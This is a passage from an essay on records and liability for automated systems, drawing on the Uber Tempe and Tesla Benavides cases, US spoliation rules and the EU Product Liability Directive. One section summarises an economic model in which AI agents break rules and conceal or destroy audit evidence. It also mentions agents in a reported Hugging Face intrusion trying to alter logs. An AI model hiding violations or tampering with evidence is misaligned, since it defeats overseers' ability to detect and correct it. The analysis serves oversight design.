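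The criminal cases went differently. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, although a preliminary NTSB report had already described the disabled brakes. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests, but nobody else was prosecuted.

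The evidence against Vasquez was real, and it was unusually easy to use because a camera inside the car had filmed her looking away from the road. Uber's part, by contrast, consisted of many decisions by several people over months. The NTSB understood those decisions best, but it can only issue findings and recommendations, and better logs wouldn't have given it the power to do more.

### The crash data Tesla couldn't find

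In Tempe the investigators had the data. The family in *Benavides v. Tesla* went without crucial data for more than five years.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked car and then a young couple, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

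After a crash, a Tesla's computer compresses its data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company, which can use it to produce a video of what the car detected and planned. The plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla searched its index by the identifiers of the car's computer and the trip, found no match and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot, although it was on Tesla's servers the whole time.

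Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how the plaintiffs recovered the data. The car had uploaded the snapshot moments after the crash and received a confirmation. It had also automatically marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy too. But the Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computer, and the plaintiffs obtained it in 2024. Tesla proposed switching the computer on, but a hacker known online as greentheonly objected because that could start updates that overwrote the data. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found both the snapshot and the confirmation within minutes.

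The recovered video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, the car would have reached them in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee. Tesla's lawyer argued from the same video that McGee would have had time to react if he had been looking. The data established what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide what the car and its driver should have done.

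The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible. Marquette Law School (2025) reports that the judgment required Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish the defendant.

Tesla maintains that the car wasn't defective and that McGee alone caused the crash. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) also argued that the dispute over the data had prejudiced the jury. The plaintiffs called three witnesses solely to discuss it. Judge Beth Bloom then ruled that Tesla's handling of data after the crash had no bearing on punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. One of the plaintiffs' experts later told reporters she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Tesla's objection is reasonable, because losing a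 file in 2019 can't make a car built earlier more dangerous.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had argued that carmakers don't insure the world against reckless drivers (Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). The company appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. Business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla because they fear the verdict will discourage new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The plaintiffs replied in September that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

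Investigators had trouble reading Tesla's crash data even before the Key Largo crash. After an earlier fatal accident, Fortune (2018) reported that Tesla stored the data in a format only the company could read, whereas investigators can easily read an airliner's recorders. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* could get the data decoded without Tesla because the police had kept a damaged computer for years and someone outside the company knew how to decode it. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened access and that he couldn't extract the data from a crash today.

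### What US courts do about missing evidence

When Tesla's mistake came to light, the plaintiffs asked Bloom to enter a *default judgment*, which would have made Tesla lose without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Under Rule 37 of the federal civil rules, a penalty that severe normally requires bad faith, harm to the other side's case, and a finding that no milder penalty would be enough. Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but wasn't persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. The plaintiffs also had everything they needed three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs for obtaining and testing the data, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

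She applied the part of the rule that covers disobeyed court orders, because the data still existed. Another part, Rule 37(e), covers electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost through lack of reasonable care and can't replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may do what is necessary to cure the harm. The judge may tell the jury to assume the lost information was unfavourable, or end the case, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

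The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2016) explained that preservation standards had differed between courts, leading companies to spend excessive effort and money on preservation, and that the rule's drafters wanted to stop this. In the case before it, a company in a dispute with Chrysler had discarded its old messages when it changed email providers. The court granted sanctions, but not the ones Chrysler had requested.

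Automatic deletion can have very different consequences under these rules. In a 2022 case that the law firm Sidley summarises, the defendant lost evidence through an automatic process. The judge found the defendant at least negligent, made it pay 75% of the cost of the sanctions motion, and left the jury to decide whether the loss was intentional. Jurors could hold the loss against the defendant only if they found that it was. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes how AllRide, a self-driving startup, left an auto-delete setting on and lost emails across the whole company. AllRide had also wiped laptops and moved staff to an app with disappearing messages. The judge struck out its defence and entered default against it.

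A lender could therefore expect to pay some costs if it carelessly let a clean-up script delete the woman's record after her lawyer had written. To get more, she would have to prove intent, and the lender would hold the evidence of it.

### Presumptions in the EU's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers liability for defective products and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so a car sold before then stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2028.

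Under Article 9, a person claiming compensation must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, so handing over a million lines of unexplained log entries might not be enough.

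The claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Article 10 lets the court presume some of this:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- The court presumes that a proven defect caused the damage if damage of that kind typically results from such a defect.
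- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but it will usually need records to do so. If a court in the EU ordered a carmaker in Tesla's position to produce a snapshot from its own servers and the carmaker failed to, the court could presume that the car was defective, and the carmaker would have to show otherwise. The claimant wouldn't have to prove that the carmaker had hidden the file.

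Article 9 of the directive covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so a company that never recorded anything has nothing to disclose. The directive partly closes this gap by treating a missing log as a safety breach where the law requires logging, as Article 12 of the AI Act will for high-risk systems. Courts will have to decide what to do when a company lawfully deleted records before anyone complained.

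The directive wouldn't help the woman who was refused a loan. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses like hers. She would have to rely on consumer, discrimination or data protection law, which have different rules of proof.

### Audits of someone who can hide the evidence

These rules apply after a claim is made. A regulator could also inspect records at random, and economists usually argue that inspections can be rare if the penalty is high enough. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask whether this still works when the inspected party can tamper with the evidence. In their model, an AI agent chooses whether to break a rule and, if so, how much effort to put into hiding the violation. The provider that trains the agent chooses how often to audit and how large a penalty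 to write into the agent's training objective.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of an audit, a 50% chance that the evidence survives until then, and a fine of 100. The expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. If the provider doubles the chance of an audit to 40% and the agent cuts the evidence's chance of survival to 25%, the expected fine is still 10.

A second invented example shows why an agent might respond to audits this way. The agent gains 15 by breaking the rule and nothing by obeying it, and the fine is 100. It can leave the evidence intact, or spend 5 to halve the chance that the evidence survives.

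| Chance of audit | Gain from breaking the rule openly | Gain from breaking it and hiding it | What the agent does | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 15 − 9 = 6 | 15 − 5 − 4.5 = 5.5 | Breaks the rule openly | 9% |
| 15% | 15 − 15 = 0 | 15 − 5 − 7.5 = 2.5 | Breaks the rule and hides it | 7.5% |
| 21% | 15 − 21 = −6 | 15 − 5 − 10.5 = −0.5 | Obeys | No violation |

In the example, raising the audit rate from 9% to 15% makes the provider *less* likely to catch the violation. Gans and Holden prove that this can happen in general, and that the extra concealment can also increase the harm to other people. Audits deter the agent in the example once the chance of an audit exceeds 20%. With a fine of 1,000, a chance just above 2% would be enough.

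That changes if the agent can destroy the evidence completely for less than the violation is worth. If the violation is worth 15 to the agent and it can destroy the evidence for 12, it gains 3 by breaking the rule, however often the provider audits and however large the fine. The provider then has to make the evidence harder to destroy, for instance by keeping a copy of the log on a machine the agent can't reach, or make the violation worth less to the agent.

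In the model, rare audits with heavy penalties can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives, the agent can't find out whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task. If the agent can pay to discover the audit plan, deterrence requires a minimum audit rate, however large the penalty.

Gans and Holden apply this to the Hugging Face intrusion, and their diagnosis suggests that good records are not enough to prevent misconduct. The evidence of the agents' main violation survived the observed attempts to alter it. But the agents expected nothing worse than disqualification, which could only take away their credit for a task. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so an agent that stopped would get no credit anyway. OpenAI could have given some credit for stopping.

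The model applies only partly to companies. Gans and Holden believe that the mechanisms apply to people too, but a provider can write any penalty into a training objective, while a regulator's fines are limited by law and by how much money companies have. A regulator that can't raise the fine depends more on the evidence surviving. The model also assumes that the agent understands its odds correctly, which a busy lender may not.

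### Blame that lands on the nearest person

Many people see the Tempe case as an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The comparison fits Vasquez only partly, because she could have watched the road. But Uber had given one person a dull job that demanded constant attention, and had rarely checked how she was doing it.

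Detailed logs can make this worse. Software records the lowest-ranking people most closely because they click the buttons. If the lender's log shows that a clerk approved a refusal after four seconds, a reviewer can blame the clerk within minutes. The log doesn't show that a manager had told the clerk to finish 900 cases a day, which leaves 32 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift.

The remedy is to record the target, and the name of whoever set it, where a reviewer of the approval will find it. Accountability also depends on the forum. Like the Tempe prosecution, *Benavides* involved a distracted driver, but its jury heard evidence about both the driver and the company and could divide responsibility between them. In the Tempe prosecution, Vasquez was the only defendant, so the court could not assign part of the responsibility to anyone else.

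### Records that nobody acts on

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford object more broadly in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people too easily assume that seeing inside a system lets them control it. Revealing wrongdoing can change nothing if the people who see it have no power, and a company can hide important information in a mass of detail. Williams and colleagues cite them for the related point that information is of little use unless someone can understand it.

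This is correct, and better logging doesn't change it. If the woman receives a complete record with valid proofs but no ombudsman will hear her case, she knows exactly how the lender wronged her but still has no loan. Access to records can be just as unequal. According to *HANSARD*, parties that use evidence from proprietary systems against people routinely withhold that evidence from them.

But a forum without records is weak too. Benavides Leon's family had a case in court from 2021, but the court's orders didn't get them the snapshot. Their lawyers were preparing to go to trial without it when they decided to turn to the police. They might still have won, but they would have had to argue about what the car detected without the best evidence.

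The lender can connect its records to a forum before anything goes wrong. The refusal letter could give the ombudsman's address along with the receipt code, and the lender could agree in advance which records it will hand over, in what form and by when. A regulator can make those commitments compulsory.

### Reasons not to keep a record

A company that expects someone to use its records against it has a motive to keep fewer. A lawyer might advise the head of lending to discuss doubts about the assistant by phone and write "in line with policy" on the form. Keeping doubts off the record is easier than altering a log and harder to detect. Rule 37(e) doesn't prevent this, because it punishes parties for losing information they should have preserved and doesn't require anyone to create information. Employees may have the same motive, which would help explain the resistance that Chappidi and colleagues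 found.

One response is to limit how the evidence can be used in court. US law keeps NTSB accident reports out of civil suits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be frank with investigators. But it also means juries may not hear the conclusions of the people who know most about an accident. In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom excluded the NTSB's opinions and findings on cause from a 2016 report that the plaintiffs wanted to use.

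Where people can get badly hurt, the better response is to require companies to keep logs and to presume against any company that can't produce them, so that a company can't protect itself by keeping no records. The presumption works less well for conversations and reasons, since no law can require a manager to write down every doubt. An ombudsman could still treat a one-line reason for a risky approval as evidence that nobody had thought about the risk.

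Companies also underestimate how often records help them. If the head of lending had considered the danger of mixed-up files and ordered a check that later failed, only a record made at the time would prove it. Tesla's lawyer told the *Benavides* jury that the snapshot was "an amazingly helpful piece of information" for the company's defence. Tesla had gone without the snapshot for years because it couldn't find the file on its own servers.
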